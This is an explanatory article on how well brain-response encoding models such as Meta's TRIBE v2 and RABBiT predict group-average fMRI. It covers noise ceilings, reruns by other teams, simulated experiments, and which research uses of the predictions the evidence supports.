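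Small groups favour the model when researchers score it against individual scans. The true ceiling in this case is √ρ, and the leave-one-out correlation underestimates it because the average of the other people is noisy. In a group of six with a ρ of 0.045, a model would exceed the leave-one-out correlation if its correlation with the shared response were above 0.44. With 176 people and the same ρ, it would need to be above 0.94. The leave-one-out correlation is therefore a reliable ceiling for predicting individuals only when the group is large.

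### An estimated ceiling for TRIBE v2

For HCP, a ρ of 0.045 gives the average response of 176 viewers a reliability of 0.89, so the ceiling for R_group is √0.89 ≈ 0.94. Dividing an R_group of 0.4 by this ceiling gives a normalized correlation of about 0.42. Squaring that gives 0.18, so the prediction explains about 18% of the variance in the shared response.

Under the same assumptions, we can also calculate what TRIBE v2 would score against noisier targets. Only the 0.40 in this table is a published result.

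| What the prediction is scored against | Perfect model | TRIBE v2 | Normalized correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One viewer's scan | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Average of six viewers | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Average of 176 viewers | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Without normalization, the same model would seem more than four times as good in the last row as in the first.

Noise in the HCP average explains little of the model's shortfall. The prediction accounts for 16% of the variance in the average, and correcting for noise raises this only to 18%. The rest of the gap comes from the limits of the model and its training data.

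Rounding in the two published scores makes little difference to the share. If the median viewer scored 0.18 or 0.22 instead of 0.20, the share would still be about 18%. If R_group were 0.38 or 0.42, the share would be 16% or 20%, respectively.

The more serious weakness is that the calculation uses one ρ for the whole cortex. In the earlier example, only half of the cortex responds to the film, and in that half the median viewer scores 0.4 and the model 0.8. The ceiling would then be 0.99 in the responsive half and zero in the other, or about 0.49 on average. TRIBE v2 would reach 81% of its ceiling and capture about two-thirds of the shared response in the responsive half. This example is extreme, but much of the cortex responds weakly to any given film or story. The 18% is therefore an illustration of the method, and the true figure could be considerably higher.

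Researchers could measure the ceiling directly by dividing the 176 viewers at random into two groups of 88, correlating the groups' averages at each vertex and applying the split-half formula. If ρ were 0.045 at every vertex, the two averages would correlate at about 0.8. A map of the measured values would show where in the cortex viewers share a response that the model could predict, and how much of that response it misses.

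### The first TRIBE model's 54%

Meta's researchers did publish a ceiling analysis for the first TRIBE model. It predicted the responses of four people whose scans it had trained on, averaged over 1,000 areas of the brain called parcels. Each person had watched two films twice, *Hidden Figures* and the nature documentary *Life*. d'Ascoli and colleagues correlated the two viewings for each parcel and used the result, ρ_self, to calculate the ceiling:

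ρ_max = √(2 / (1 + 1/ρ_self))

The model's normalized correlation averaged 0.54 across the parcels, with a spread of 0.1. The model came closest to the noise ceiling in auditory and language areas.

d'Ascoli and colleagues write that the model therefore "captures 54% of explainable variance on average". But 0.54 is a ratio of correlations, and Schoppe and colleagues, whose paper they cite for the method, square it to get the share of explainable variance. Squaring 0.54 gives 29%. The same slip occurs elsewhere. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* also describes the unsquared ratio as a "fraction of variation".

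There may be a second error, in the opposite direction. The formula gives the ceiling for the average of two viewings. That is the right ceiling if d'Ascoli and colleagues averaged each person's two scans before scoring the model, but the paper does not mention this step. If they scored the model against single scans, the right ceiling is √ρ_self, which is lower.

One can estimate how much this matters from the model's mean correlation of 0.31. If that is the score behind the 0.54, the ceiling would be about 0.57, which implies a ρ_self of about 0.20.

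| Recording the model was scored against | Ceiling | Normalized correlation | Share of explainable variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two viewings | 0.57 | 0.54 | 29% |
| Single viewing | 0.44 | 0.70 | 49% |

If the model was scored against single viewings, the two errors nearly cancel, and the published 54% is about right. But the high scores in auditory and language areas are a reason to doubt that it was scored this way. If ρ_self were 0.5 in one of these areas, any normalized correlation above 0.87 would rise above 1 when recalculated with the ceiling for a single viewing. Scores very close to the published ceiling would therefore suggest that the researchers averaged the viewings.

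The films are another possible mismatch. A noise ceiling applies only to the recordings used to calculate it, and people may respond more consistently to *Hidden Figures* than to an episode of *Friends*. The paper does not specify whether the 0.54 comes only from the two repeated films.

The 0.54 for the first TRIBE and the estimated 0.42 for TRIBE v2 come from different tests, so they also don't show that Meta's model got worse. The first TRIBE predicted responses in large parcels for people it was trained on, using data that still contained slow drifts, while the TRIBE v2 estimate is for new people, at single vertices, after detrending.

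### How the choice of ceiling changes a result

A study of vision shows how much can depend on this choice. In *Neural Encoding and Decoding with Deep Learning for Dynamic Natural Vision*, Wen, Shi and colleagues (2016) showed three people the same 40 minutes of silent video clips ten times and predicted their brain responses with features from an image-recognition network. Their scans later became part of TRIBE v2's training data. To find the upper bound for their model, Wen and colleagues averaged the responses from five viewings and correlated the result with the average of the other five.

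The correlation between the two halves' averages is lower than the true ceiling because both averages contain noise, whereas a perfect model's prediction contains none. Suppose the halves correlate at 0.6 and the model scores 0.5.

| Ceiling | Value | Apparent share of explainable variance |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two halves | 0.60 | 69% |
| Perfect model, scored against the average of five viewings | 0.77 | 42% |
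| Perfect model, scored against the average of all ten | 0.87 | 33% |

Wen and colleagues describe the first half of the viewings as an ideal control model for predicting the second half. This is a reasonable benchmark because it compares the model with five real recordings of the same person, but it isn't an upper bound. A good enough model could predict the second half more accurately, just as TRIBE v2 predicts the typical response better than most people's scans do.

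Like ordinary correlation, normalized correlation does not depend on the size of the predicted response. Schoppe and colleagues compared it with an older measure, signal power explained, which also penalizes predictions whose swings are too large. They tested both on models of neurons in the auditory cortex of anaesthetized ferrets. Some models that captured 20–30% of the explainable variance, as measured by squared normalized correlation, had negative scores on the older measure.

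Schoppe and colleagues prefer normalized correlation because errors in the size of the predicted response are easy to fix by multiplying the prediction by a constant. Normalized correlation is a reasonable way to judge whether a model predicts the right pattern over time, but even a value near 1 would not show that the model predicts how strongly a scene will activate a region.

### Does more training data still help?

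d'Ascoli and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence that TRIBE v2 can improve. They trained it on increasing amounts of data from the four people who had watched *Friends* and several films, then tested it on new recordings from the same people. Accuracy rose log-linearly, which means that each doubling of the data added about the same amount to the correlation. It had not levelled off when they ran out of data. They conclude that the ceiling for predicting brain activity "is yet to be reached".

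The first TRIBE model showed the same pattern. When d'Ascoli and colleagues gave a text-only version more of the preceding dialogue, its accuracy was also still rising at 1,024 words, so better use of context may help, in addition to more scans.

A rising curve shows that a model is below its ceiling, but not how far below. With log-linear growth, each equal gain takes twice as much data as the last, and the growth must eventually stop because a correlation can't exceed the ceiling.

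The curve also shows accuracy for the four people in the training data, not R_group. Some of the gain could come from learning those people's individual responses, which would not help the model predict the response of a group of people it wasn't trained on.

Adding data from new people doesn't always help. Moussa and Toneva trained RABBiT on about 234 hours of scans from six *Friends* viewers, then added about 63 hours from six people who had listened to podcasts. The combined model did slightly worse on four Narratives stories, with a mean correlation of 0.108 instead of 0.117, even though the added scans were of people listening to stories. It predicted new *Friends* recordings as well as before, so Moussa and Toneva rule out too little training as the cause and suspect differences between the datasets.

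## Do other teams and other models find the same?

RABBiT, a model built by a different team, also matches group averages better than a typical listener's scan does. Moussa and Toneva described it in July 2026 and tested it on two of the datasets that Meta had used. They also ran TRIBE v2 on the same recordings. They don't state whether TRIBE v2 outperformed single listeners' scans, but their regional results suggest that it did in at least some language areas.

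### A smaller model that uses only sound

RABBiT is about 80 times smaller than TRIBE v2 and differs from it in most other respects.

| | TRIBE v2 | RABBiT |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Video, sound and text | Sound |
| People in the training data | 25 | 6 |
| Hours of training scans | 452 | 234 |
| Training material | *Friends*, films, podcasts and short videos | *Friends* |
| Training reduces | Squared error | Squared error, plus a penalty for low correlation |
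| Output | 20,484 vertices across the cortex | About 41,000 vertices in 30 regions, on a finer map |

An existing speech network, Wav2Vec 2.0, first converts each second of sound into 50 sets of features. TRIBE v2 leaves its feature models unchanged, but Moussa and Toneva add a small number of trainable weights to the speech network so that its features predict brain responses better, which they call brain-tuning. A two-layer transformer then learns which moments of the speech matter for each of the 30 regions.

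RABBiT's final stage adds a pattern common to all six training participants and a smaller correction for each person. For new listeners, it uses the average of the six corrections. When Moussa and Toneva set that average to zero, the predictions lost about half their signal, so the corrections must also contain some of the typical response.

The two models share some training data. The six *Friends* viewers took part in a Canadian project called Courtois NeuroMod, and d'Ascoli and colleagues trained TRIBE v2 on recordings from four of them, because the other two viewers' recordings were not yet public.

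### How RABBiT compared with single listeners

The seven Narratives stories last between 7.5 and 56 minutes. The English version of Le Petit Prince lasts about 93 minutes, and its 49 listeners were scanned with a different make of scanner from the one used for RABBiT's training data. Moussa and Toneva report 324 participants in total, but they add up the listeners to each story, so anyone who heard two stories would be counted twice.

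Both datasets were part of Meta's original test, so the new study checks the effect with another team's methods and another model, but not with new listeners. Moussa and Toneva chose RABBiT's main settings using *Friends* clips held back from training, so they did not tune the model to the stories.

Averaged over the language regions, RABBiT's R_group was higher than the mean leave-one-out correlation of a single listener in both datasets. This differs slightly from Meta's result, because RABBiT beat the average listener, while d'Ascoli and colleagues claim that TRIBE v2 beat most individuals.

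Moussa and Toneva give exact scores for the frontal lobe, averaged over four Narratives stories, and include a second version of RABBiT that covers the whole cortex.

| Frontal region | Single listener | RABBiT | Whole-cortex RABBiT | Whole-cortex score ÷ listener's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broca's area | 0.100 | 0.188 | 0.174 | 1.8 |
| Middle frontal gyrus and nearby areas | 0.115 | 0.183 | 0.167 | 1.4 |
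| Medial prefrontal cortex | 0.070 | 0.124 | 0.139 | 2.0 |
| Lateral prefrontal cortex | 0.083 | – | 0.117 | 1.4 |
| Cingulate cortex | 0.043 | – | 0.094 | 2.2 |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | 0.033 | – | 0.077 | 2.4 |
| Frontal pole | 0.039 | – | 0.074 | 1.9 |

The model leads in every region, including those where listeners' brain responses have little in common. All the scores are low, though. Even in Broca's area, RABBiT accounts for less than 4% of the variance in the group average.

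Moussa and Toneva say in their abstract that RABBiT also surpasses "predictions based on group averages". That wording is easy to misread because RABBiT's score measures how well it predicts the group average, while the leave-one-out correlation measures how well the average of the other listeners predicts one person's scan.

The average of other listeners' scans predicts one person's scan better than RABBiT does. Moussa and Toneva compared the two on a 13-minute stretch of one story, with the signal averaged over each language region. By their estimate, the other listeners' average accounted for about 9.5% of the variance in a listener's scan. RABBiT accounted for 4.8%, even after they had adapted it to that listener. The average combined about 19 people, so this result fits the earlier estimate that one prediction is worth roughly four to six people's scans.

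### Did TRIBE v2 beat single listeners in the rerun?

Moussa and Toneva plot TRIBE v2's scores alongside the single-listener benchmark, both by region and for the whole brain, but in their text they compare TRIBE v2 only with RABBiT and with Meta's published results.

RABBiT outperformed TRIBE v2 most in auditory and temporal language regions. The two models performed similarly in frontal language regions, and TRIBE v2 was better in the precuneus and the neighbouring posterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain towards the back. The significance tests treat each story or study as one data point, and with so few data points they could have missed a small difference in the frontal regions.

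The evidence that TRIBE v2 beat single listeners is strongest in the frontal language regions. If it scored about as well as RABBiT in Broca's area, it would have reached roughly 0.19, compared with 0.10 for a single listener. However, Moussa and Toneva describe both models as "near" the single-listener benchmark in these regions, which is hard to reconcile with a score almost twice as high. The exact scores come from four stories and the description from the full set, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

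In the primary auditory cortex, RABBiT scored about twice as high as a single listener, so TRIBE v2 could have scored up to 0.28 below RABBiT and still matched the typical listener. Across all language regions, TRIBE v2 scored 0.10 below RABBiT in the one Narratives story for which Moussa and Toneva report the gap. The gap was probably larger in the auditory cortex, but it would have to be nearly three times as large for TRIBE v2 to score below the typical listener.

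TRIBE v2's whole-brain scores on several Narratives stories fell within Meta's published range, which is consistent with the original claim. They don't separately confirm it, because a score within that range could still be below the benchmark for a particular story.

### Was the test fair to TRIBE v2?

Moussa and Toneva replaced TRIBE v2's video features with zeros because the listeners had nothing to watch. The missing video is probably the least serious concern, since TRIBE v2 was often trained without video.

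A missing transcript could matter more. TRIBE v2 takes its text features from a transcript that gives the time of each word, and Moussa and Toneva don't say whether they supplied one. When d'Ascoli and colleagues trained separate versions of the model on video, sound and text, the text version was the most accurate in language areas and much of the prefrontal lobe. A missing transcript should therefore have hurt TRIBE v2 most in frontal language regions, but those are the regions where it kept up with RABBiT. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model had the text.

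Moussa and Toneva also fed the audio to TRIBE v2 in chunks of about 62 seconds and joined the predictions. Meta trained the model on 100-second windows. If the model processed each chunk separately, it had less context than usual, especially at the start of a chunk.

Timing may also make the comparison unfair. A prediction that runs a few seconds early or late can score badly even if its shape is right. Where the stories lacked reliable timing information, Moussa and Toneva lined up the predicted and measured responses in the auditory cortex. For RABBiT, this meant a shift of three images (4.5 seconds) for one story, two images for another and none for a third. For TRIBE v2, they corrected for when the audio began and kept the model's fixed five-second delay, but they describe no similar adjustment.

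They checked whether timing explained RABBiT's lead by shifting the alignment one image in each direction, which is 1.5 seconds for Narratives and 2 seconds for Le Petit Prince.

| Recording | RABBiT's lead, one image earlier | Lead at the chosen timing | Lead, one image later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Narratives story | 0.095 | 0.100 | 0.097 |
| One section of Le Petit Prince | 0.115 | 0.124 | 0.138 |

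The lead hardly changed, so a small error can't explain it in these two recordings. The check doesn't rule out a larger error in other stories, but a large error is less likely because it would probably have pushed TRIBE v2's whole-brain scores below Meta's range.

RABBiT had one more advantage, because its training, unlike TRIBE v2's, directly rewarded correlation, the measure used in the test.

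These concerns affect the comparison between the models, but they don't weaken the evidence that RABBiT beat the average listener. If the test put TRIBE v2 at a disadvantage, its true lead over single listeners would be larger than the one measured in the rerun.

### Other reruns of TRIBE v2

Several other teams used TRIBE v2 or its design in 2026, but for different tests. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) reports that the weights Meta released contain nothing specific to any individual. The model gave the same predictions for all four *Friends* viewers in its training data. Users of the released version can therefore repeat the group comparison, but they can't get a personal prediction without further training.

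*Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026) used TRIBE v2 to predict which of two kinds of visualization would produce a stronger response in nine areas of the cortex. In the experiment on colour, its predictions matched the results of an earlier fMRI study in seven of the nine areas. Random guessing would match at least seven about 9% of the time if the areas were independent. The test only compares which response is stronger, so the model could pass it without predicting how anyone's response changes from moment to moment.

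In the largest of these studies, *When Model Complexity Matters in Cross-Subject Naturalistic fMRI Prediction*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained TRIBE v2's architecture from scratch on 107 HCP viewers, along with several other models, and predicted the scans of 32 other viewers. Both groups had watched the same films, so a model could do well by learning the average response to each scene, which would not help with a new film.

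Zhao and colleagues scored the models against individual viewers, so their study doesn't test Meta's claim, but it does show how much the choice of target matters. Three of the models that received the viewer's last eight fMRI images as well as the film predicted up to the next four images better than any model that received only the film. A recent scan of the same person helps a lot in predicting that person's signal, including its noise, but is a poor guide to the group average.

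Their results also suggest that predicting responses in HCP does not require a complex model. A linear model scored within about 1% of MIRAGE on HCP, though MIRAGE was clearly better on the other two datasets. MIRAGE is a more elaborate network that also predicts responses from the film alone.

### Earlier work with HCP films

Khosla, Ngo and colleagues predicted group responses to the HCP films years before TRIBE v2. In *Cortical response to naturalistic stimuli is largely predictable with deep neural networks* (2020), they built group-level models from 158 viewers. The models combined sight and sound and took account of earlier moments in the film. They made good predictions across large areas of the cortex, including frontal areas. The researchers present this as evidence about how the brain processes films, not as a test of whether a model predicts the group response better than one viewer's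 scan does.

In a smaller study of ten HCP viewers, Khosla and colleagues found that a model trained on all ten predicted each person's scan better than models trained on that person alone. For responses to sound, a neural network trained on one viewer did worse than linear regression, but the same type of network did best when trained on all ten. They suggest that most of the improvement came from combining people's data rather than from the network's design. This is related to Meta's result, because data from other people helped overcome the noise in one person's scans. But they scored the predictions against individuals, so their study did not test whether a model can match a group's average better than its members do.

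### Why the effect isn't specific to TRIBE v2

RABBiT and TRIBE v2 differ in size, inputs and architecture, but both predict the typical brain response better than a single noisy scan does. The advantage therefore seems to depend more on the comparison with a noisy scan than on Meta's particular design.

Even a weaker version of RABBiT might beat the average listener. Without brain-tuning, its accuracy on new listeners fell to about 60% of its usual level. If it fell by the same proportion in every brain region, Moussa and Toneva's figures imply that it would score about 0.33 in the primary auditory cortex, compared with 0.27 for the average listener, and 0.11 in Broca's area, compared with 0.10. Using a larger speech network made almost no difference to the full model's accuracy.

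Two models are a small sample, especially since they share training participants and test recordings. Both also rely on speech networks from the same family. A stronger test would use a different kind of model and a new group of listeners.

A model's advantage should disappear when people's measured responses agree closely, and a study of still images fits this prediction. *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* compared eight people's responses to 515 images in brain regions that respond more strongly to certain categories, and found a median correlation of 0.71 between people. It also tested similarly selective units in 35 artificial neural networks. The median correlation between networks and people was 0.56, and no network matched a person's responses as well as another person's did.

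Two people's responses correlated at 0.71, so one person's responses would correlate with the shared response at √0.71 = 0.84. The typical network's correlation with the shared response would be only about 0.56/0.84 = 0.66, so it would also predict the group average less well than a single person's responses would. The networks were also at a disadvantage because the researchers compared the networks' existing units with the brain, whereas TRIBE v2 and RABBiT had been trained on hundreds of hours of scans.

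## When can a prediction stand in for a scan?

D'Ascoli and colleagues suggest using TRIBE v2 to pilot experiments, so that researchers can try out films, sounds or pictures on the model before they pay for scanner time. They base this on the model's success at predicting group averages, since a pilot study usually looks for the typical response. But the group comparison used whole films and stories, and a model that does well on those can still fail on the narrower questions that many fMRI experiments test, such as whether a region responds more to faces than to buildings.

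### Classic experiments on a computer

d'Ascoli and colleagues therefore simulated experiments from Individual Brain Charting (IBC), a collection of scans from volunteers who did many standard tasks. Several of these tasks are functional localizers, which find a specialized region by subtracting the response to one kind of stimulus from the response to another.

For the visual tasks, the researchers gave the model the pictures from IBC in random order, showing one for one second every eight seconds, and used the output layer for people it wasn't trained on. The predicted response peaked five seconds after each picture, as a real BOLD signal would, but largely because the model has a fixed five-second shift built in. To find the face areas, they took the peak predicted response to faces and subtracted the average response to the other categories.

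| Contrast | Where the model predicted the expected response |
|---|---|
| Faces against other pictures | Fusiform face area |
| Places against other pictures | Parahippocampal place area |
| Bodies against other pictures | Extrastriate body area |
| Written characters against other pictures | Visual word-form area |
| Speech against other sounds | Auditory association cortex and, more weakly, the superior temporal sulcus and Broca's area |
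| Sentences about emotional pain against physical pain | Temporo-parietal junction and middle temporal gyrus |
| Sentences against lists of words | Regions that process meaning, mostly on the left |
| Complex against simple sentences | Regions that process grammar, such as Broca's area, mostly on the left |

The language simulations differed more from the original experiments. IBC presented its sentences as French text, so d'Ascoli and colleagues translated them into English and gave the model a synthetic voice reading them, along with a transcript. They could not download the original film for one of the speech tasks, so they compared passages with and without speech from the collection of *Friends* episodes and films that had supplied much of the training data. This makes that contrast an easier test than the others.

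d'Ascoli and colleagues divided the cortex into 360 parcels, averaged each contrast within every parcel, and correlated the predicted values with those from IBC's participants across parcels rather than over time. The correlation was significant, and they call the match "qualitative", which is fair. The test shows that the predicted map has its high and low points in roughly the right parcels, but a correlation doesn't measure the size of the predicted differences. The test would also miss an area that was slightly out of place, since a parcel contains about 50 vertices on average.

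In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) worked in the opposite direction, choosing a region and adjusting an image step by step to raise the model's predicted response there relative to the rest of the cortex. They used no photographs to guide the search, so anything recognizable had to come from TRIBE v2 and the video network that feeds it. For the face area, the search produced eyes, noses and jaw outlines. For the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to motion, it produced streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, even though the image was a still.

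The place area gave a weaker result, with parallel lines instead of anything that looked like a place. This doesn't contradict the IBC simulation, partly because the two teams used different parcels for the place area. Bladon and Bent also replaced one of their five face images with the clearest face the method had produced, so the published faces look somewhat more consistent than the original five.

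### No map of visual position or sound frequency

All these tests concern what a stimulus is. In *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, Strawa (2026) tested whether TRIBE v2 also predicts the brain's maps of where a stimulus appears and of a sound's pitch. In the early visual cortex, neighbouring points respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, and each side of the brain responds to the opposite side of the field. In the primary auditory cortex, the preferred sound frequency changes gradually from one end to the other.

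Strawa gave the model the stimuli researchers normally use to measure these maps, including a rotating checkerboard wedge, expanding rings, a flickering pattern on one side of the screen, and tones that swept from 175 hertz to 5.6 kilohertz. Strawa also used moving and still dots to test the response to motion. For each vertex, Strawa found the position or frequency that best explained the predicted time course. To check that the analysis could detect a map, Strawa first ran it on a stand-in model with built-in maps.

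| Measure | Stand-in with built-in maps | TRIBE v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the preferred direction from the centre of gaze and the standard human map | 0.997 | −0.024 |
| Preference for the opposite side of the screen (effect size) | 2.73 | 0.05 |
| Spread of preferred sound frequencies | 2.0 octaves | 0.14 octaves |
| Preference for moving over still dots in the motion area (effect size) | 3.95 | 4.31 |

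The tones covered five octaves (doublings of frequency), but the middle half of the auditory vertices preferred frequencies within 0.14 octaves, or about 10%, of each other. The motion response was strong and in the right place. Of the 1% of vertices that most preferred moving dots, 22% lay in the motion area, which makes up 0.42% of the cortex. That share fell to 10.7% when Strawa removed the silent soundtrack from the videos, still about 25 times the share expected by chance.

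The visual failure probably occurs because TRIBE v2's video features retain little information about where things are in the picture. V-JEPA 2, the network that supplies these features, divides the picture into a grid of 256 patches and computes features for each one. To keep the data manageable, d'Ascoli and colleagues averaged the features over the whole picture. A face on the left therefore produces nearly the same features as a face on the right, although moving dots still produce different features from stationary ones. The team expected the averaging to worsen predictions in areas that map the visual field. Strawa concludes that more training would not restore the map unless the design also changed, but did not test this by removing the averaging.

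Averaging does not explain the auditory failure, because the model does not average its audio features over frequency. The cause could be the speech network's features, the way later layers combine them, or the training material, which was mostly speech and film sound. Strawa repeated the test with tones of equal perceived loudness and again found no map. The template has only about 45 vertices in the primary auditory cortex, which makes a fine gradient hard to detect, but the analysis recovered the stand-in's map at the same resolution.

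For distance from the centre of gaze, how well TRIBE v2's predictions matched the human map depended on the shape of the rings. The correlation was −0.13 with the original rings and between 0.44 and 0.76 with three other designs. Strawa suspects that the model responds to some general property of the image that changes with the rings, but considers the question open. A researcher who had tried only one of the other designs might have reported that TRIBE v2 contains a map of distance.

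### Reading charts

Charts look little like the films and video clips in TRIBE v2's training data, so they test how far its predictions extend. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* simulated both experiments from a 2018 study in which 20 people in a scanner answered multiple-choice questions about charts. Bubble charts showed each observation as a separate disc, while surface charts showed the same data as a three-dimensional landscape.

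Each experiment had 60 matched pairs of charts. The researchers turned every chart into a three-second silent video, subtracted the predicted response to the bubble chart from the predicted response to the surface chart, and averaged the result over the 60 pairs. They then checked whether the difference had the same direction as in the human study.

The model matched 7 of 9 cortical regions for colour charts and 4 of 5 for greyscale ones. If the regions were independent, random guessing would match at least 11 of the 14 about 3% of the time. But brain regions often respond together, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

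The model's predictions agreed best with people's responses in visual areas. The predicted differences were up to 0.14 in the visual cortex but only 0.01 to 0.02 in frontal areas. One reason may be that the model received no question, so the simulation left out remembering the question and choosing an answer. In the left superior parietal lobule, a region involved in judging spatial relationships, people responded more strongly to colour bubble charts, while the model predicted stronger responses to surface charts. The missing question is a less convincing explanation for this mismatch.

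The researchers compared only regions where the human study had reported a difference, so their test can't measure how often the model predicts a difference where people have none. Anyone using the model to look for new effects would need to know that rate.

### Adding predictions to real scans

In *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation*, Benchetrit, Careil and colleagues (2026) used predictions to supplement scans rather than replace them. Their task was image decoding, in which a program uses a person's scan to work out which picture they were looking at. A good decoder normally needs many hours of scans from the same person.

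Benchetrit and colleagues at Meta took two existing datasets and kept between 10% and 100% of each person's training scans. They added up to 16 times as many predicted responses from TRIBE v2, all to photographs the person had never seen. They tested every decoder on real scans only and scored it by how often the correct picture was among its top ten choices.

When few real scans were available, adding predictions improved this score by up to 68%. The table shows how much real scanning the decoders that used predictions needed to match one trained on all the real scans alone.

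| | Natural Scenes Dataset (7 tesla) | BOLD5000 (3 tesla) |
|---|---|---|
| All real training scans, per person | 10 hours | 13.3 hours |
| Real scans needed with predictions added, linear decoder | 7 hours | 4 hours |
| Real scans needed with predictions added, neural-network decoder | 9 hours | 12 hours |

The gain depended on matching each prediction to its picture. When Benchetrit and colleagues shuffled the predictions among the pictures, or replaced them with random noise, the decoders did worse. In a separate test, they used all the real scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset to train a program that redraws the picture a person saw. Adding an equal number of predictions to the training data raised the pixel correlation between the redrawn and original pictures from 0.055 to 0.145.

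The linear decoders stopped improving once there were roughly four to eight predictions per real scan, and the neural-network decoders at about four, after which the scores could fall. The best ratio differed between datasets, so a laboratory would have to find the one that suits its own data. With no real scans at all, the linear decoder performed at chance on the Natural Scenes Dataset and only slightly above it on BOLD5000.

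The predictions may also save less scanning in practice. Each dataset contributed only four people, and Benchetrit and colleagues kept one scan per picture even when a person had seen it several times. People in the Natural Scenes Dataset saw each picture three times, so the "full" set of real scans included only a third of those available. A laboratory that used all three scans per picture would start with a better decoder and might gain less from the predictions.

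The study shows that an imperfect model can be used safely when the final score is based on real scans. Bad predictions would have lowered that score and the researchers would have noticed, a check they wouldn't have in a purely simulated experiment.

### Why more runs don't add participants

A group study has to show that an effect is larger than the differences between people could produce by chance. A common test divides the average effect by its uncertainty:

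t = average effect / (standard deviation between people / √number of people)

Suppose 20 people's responses to faces exceed their responses to buildings by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.30. Then t is about 1.5, below the 2.1 needed for significance at the usual 5% level.

TRIBE v2 always gives the same output for a given stimulus, so 20 runs would produce 20 identical values with a standard deviation of zero, and the t-statistic formula would divide by zero. A researcher could add random noise to make the values differ, but the result would then depend on the noise level and number of runs they chose. With an average effect of 0.10 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.30, t would be about 1.5 for 20 runs, 3.3 for 100 and 10.5 for 1,000, but none of the runs would add information about people. The person-specific layers from training could supply at most 25 different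 responses, and the released model doesn't include them.

One prediction is estimated to match the shared response about as closely as the average of four or five HCP viewers' scans, but that does not give it a sample size of five. The differences among five real scans show how uncertain their average is, and scanning more people reduces that uncertainty. A prediction has an error of unknown size, and running the model more times will not reduce it.

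Using many different stimuli does produce some spread, but it shows how much the prediction varies between stimuli. In the chart study, the predicted difference in the left superior parietal lobule was 0.038 for colour charts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.031 to 0.047 that reflects variation from one pair of charts to another. The interval excluded zero, yet the human study found the opposite effect. The intervals for the other two regions where the prediction and the human study disagreed also excluded zero.

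This limits the model's value for piloting too. Researchers often run a pilot to decide how many people to recruit, which depends on the size of the effect relative to the variation between people. TRIBE v2 doesn't estimate that variation. Strawa avoided the problem by testing whether the predicted maps lined up with known anatomy better than randomly rotated copies did. That is a legitimate test of the model, but it doesn't show whether an effect exists in a population.

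A model can correlate highly with the group average and still get a particular contrast wrong. Suppose an experiment uses a film to compare a region's responses to faces and buildings. 95% of the variance in the region's average response follows the film's brightness, and an unrelated 5% follows whether a face or a building is on screen. A model that predicted the brightness part perfectly and the face-building part exactly backwards would still have a correlation of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 with the group average.

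### Which uses the evidence supports

Choosing stimuli is the best-supported use. A laboratory with 200 film clips and enough scanner time for 40 could rank the clips by the predicted response in the face or motion area and scan people watching the top 40. If the model were wrong, the laboratory would waste some scanner time but would not publish a false result. None of the studies described here scanned people with stimuli chosen this way, so the benefit is still inferred from the simulated localizers.

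Predictions should be used to choose among natural clips or pictures, not images designed to maximize the prediction. One image that Bladon and Bent optimized had a predicted response of 0.34 in the face area, compared with 0.08 for a photograph of a real face. They attribute the gap to the optimization, which found patterns that exploit the video network, so the image may not have the same effect on a person.

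The evidence also supports using predictions to screen hypotheses before a real experiment, if they concern broad categories, motion or language. A predicted effect is a reason to run the study, but the lack of one is a poor reason to drop it if the effect might depend on a task, because d'Ascoli and colleagues model the brain as a passive observer. Adeli (2026), in *Noema*, proposes another model for screening hypotheses about how visual regions interact. With this model, a researcher can alter the predicted activity in one region and see how the predictions for other regions change. Adeli found that these changes reproduced measured correlations between regions better than a simpler model's did, but a correlation doesn't establish that one region influences another.

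Researchers disagree about whether such models will also help explain the brain. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes a published exchange between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about this question and whether an explanation would also require a model of the body.

Meta said in its announcement that it hopes for "breakthroughs in the treatment of neurological disorders", and The Decoder lists the eventual diagnosis of brain diseases among the company's intended uses. The current model can't diagnose anyone, because its only input is the stimulus and it therefore makes the same prediction for a patient as for a healthy person. Its training data also came from healthy volunteers. A doctor could compare a patient's scan with the prediction, but a poor match would be weak evidence of disease, since a typical healthy viewer's scan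 correlates at only about 0.2 with the group average.

Predictions can't support claims about one person, for the same reason. In its usage notes on Hugging Face, Meta describes the predictions as being for the "average" subject. The current version of TRIBE v2 also can't stand in for a scan in experiments that depend on position. Running it first wouldn't help a researcher compare responses to the left and right sides of a screen, or to high and low tones.
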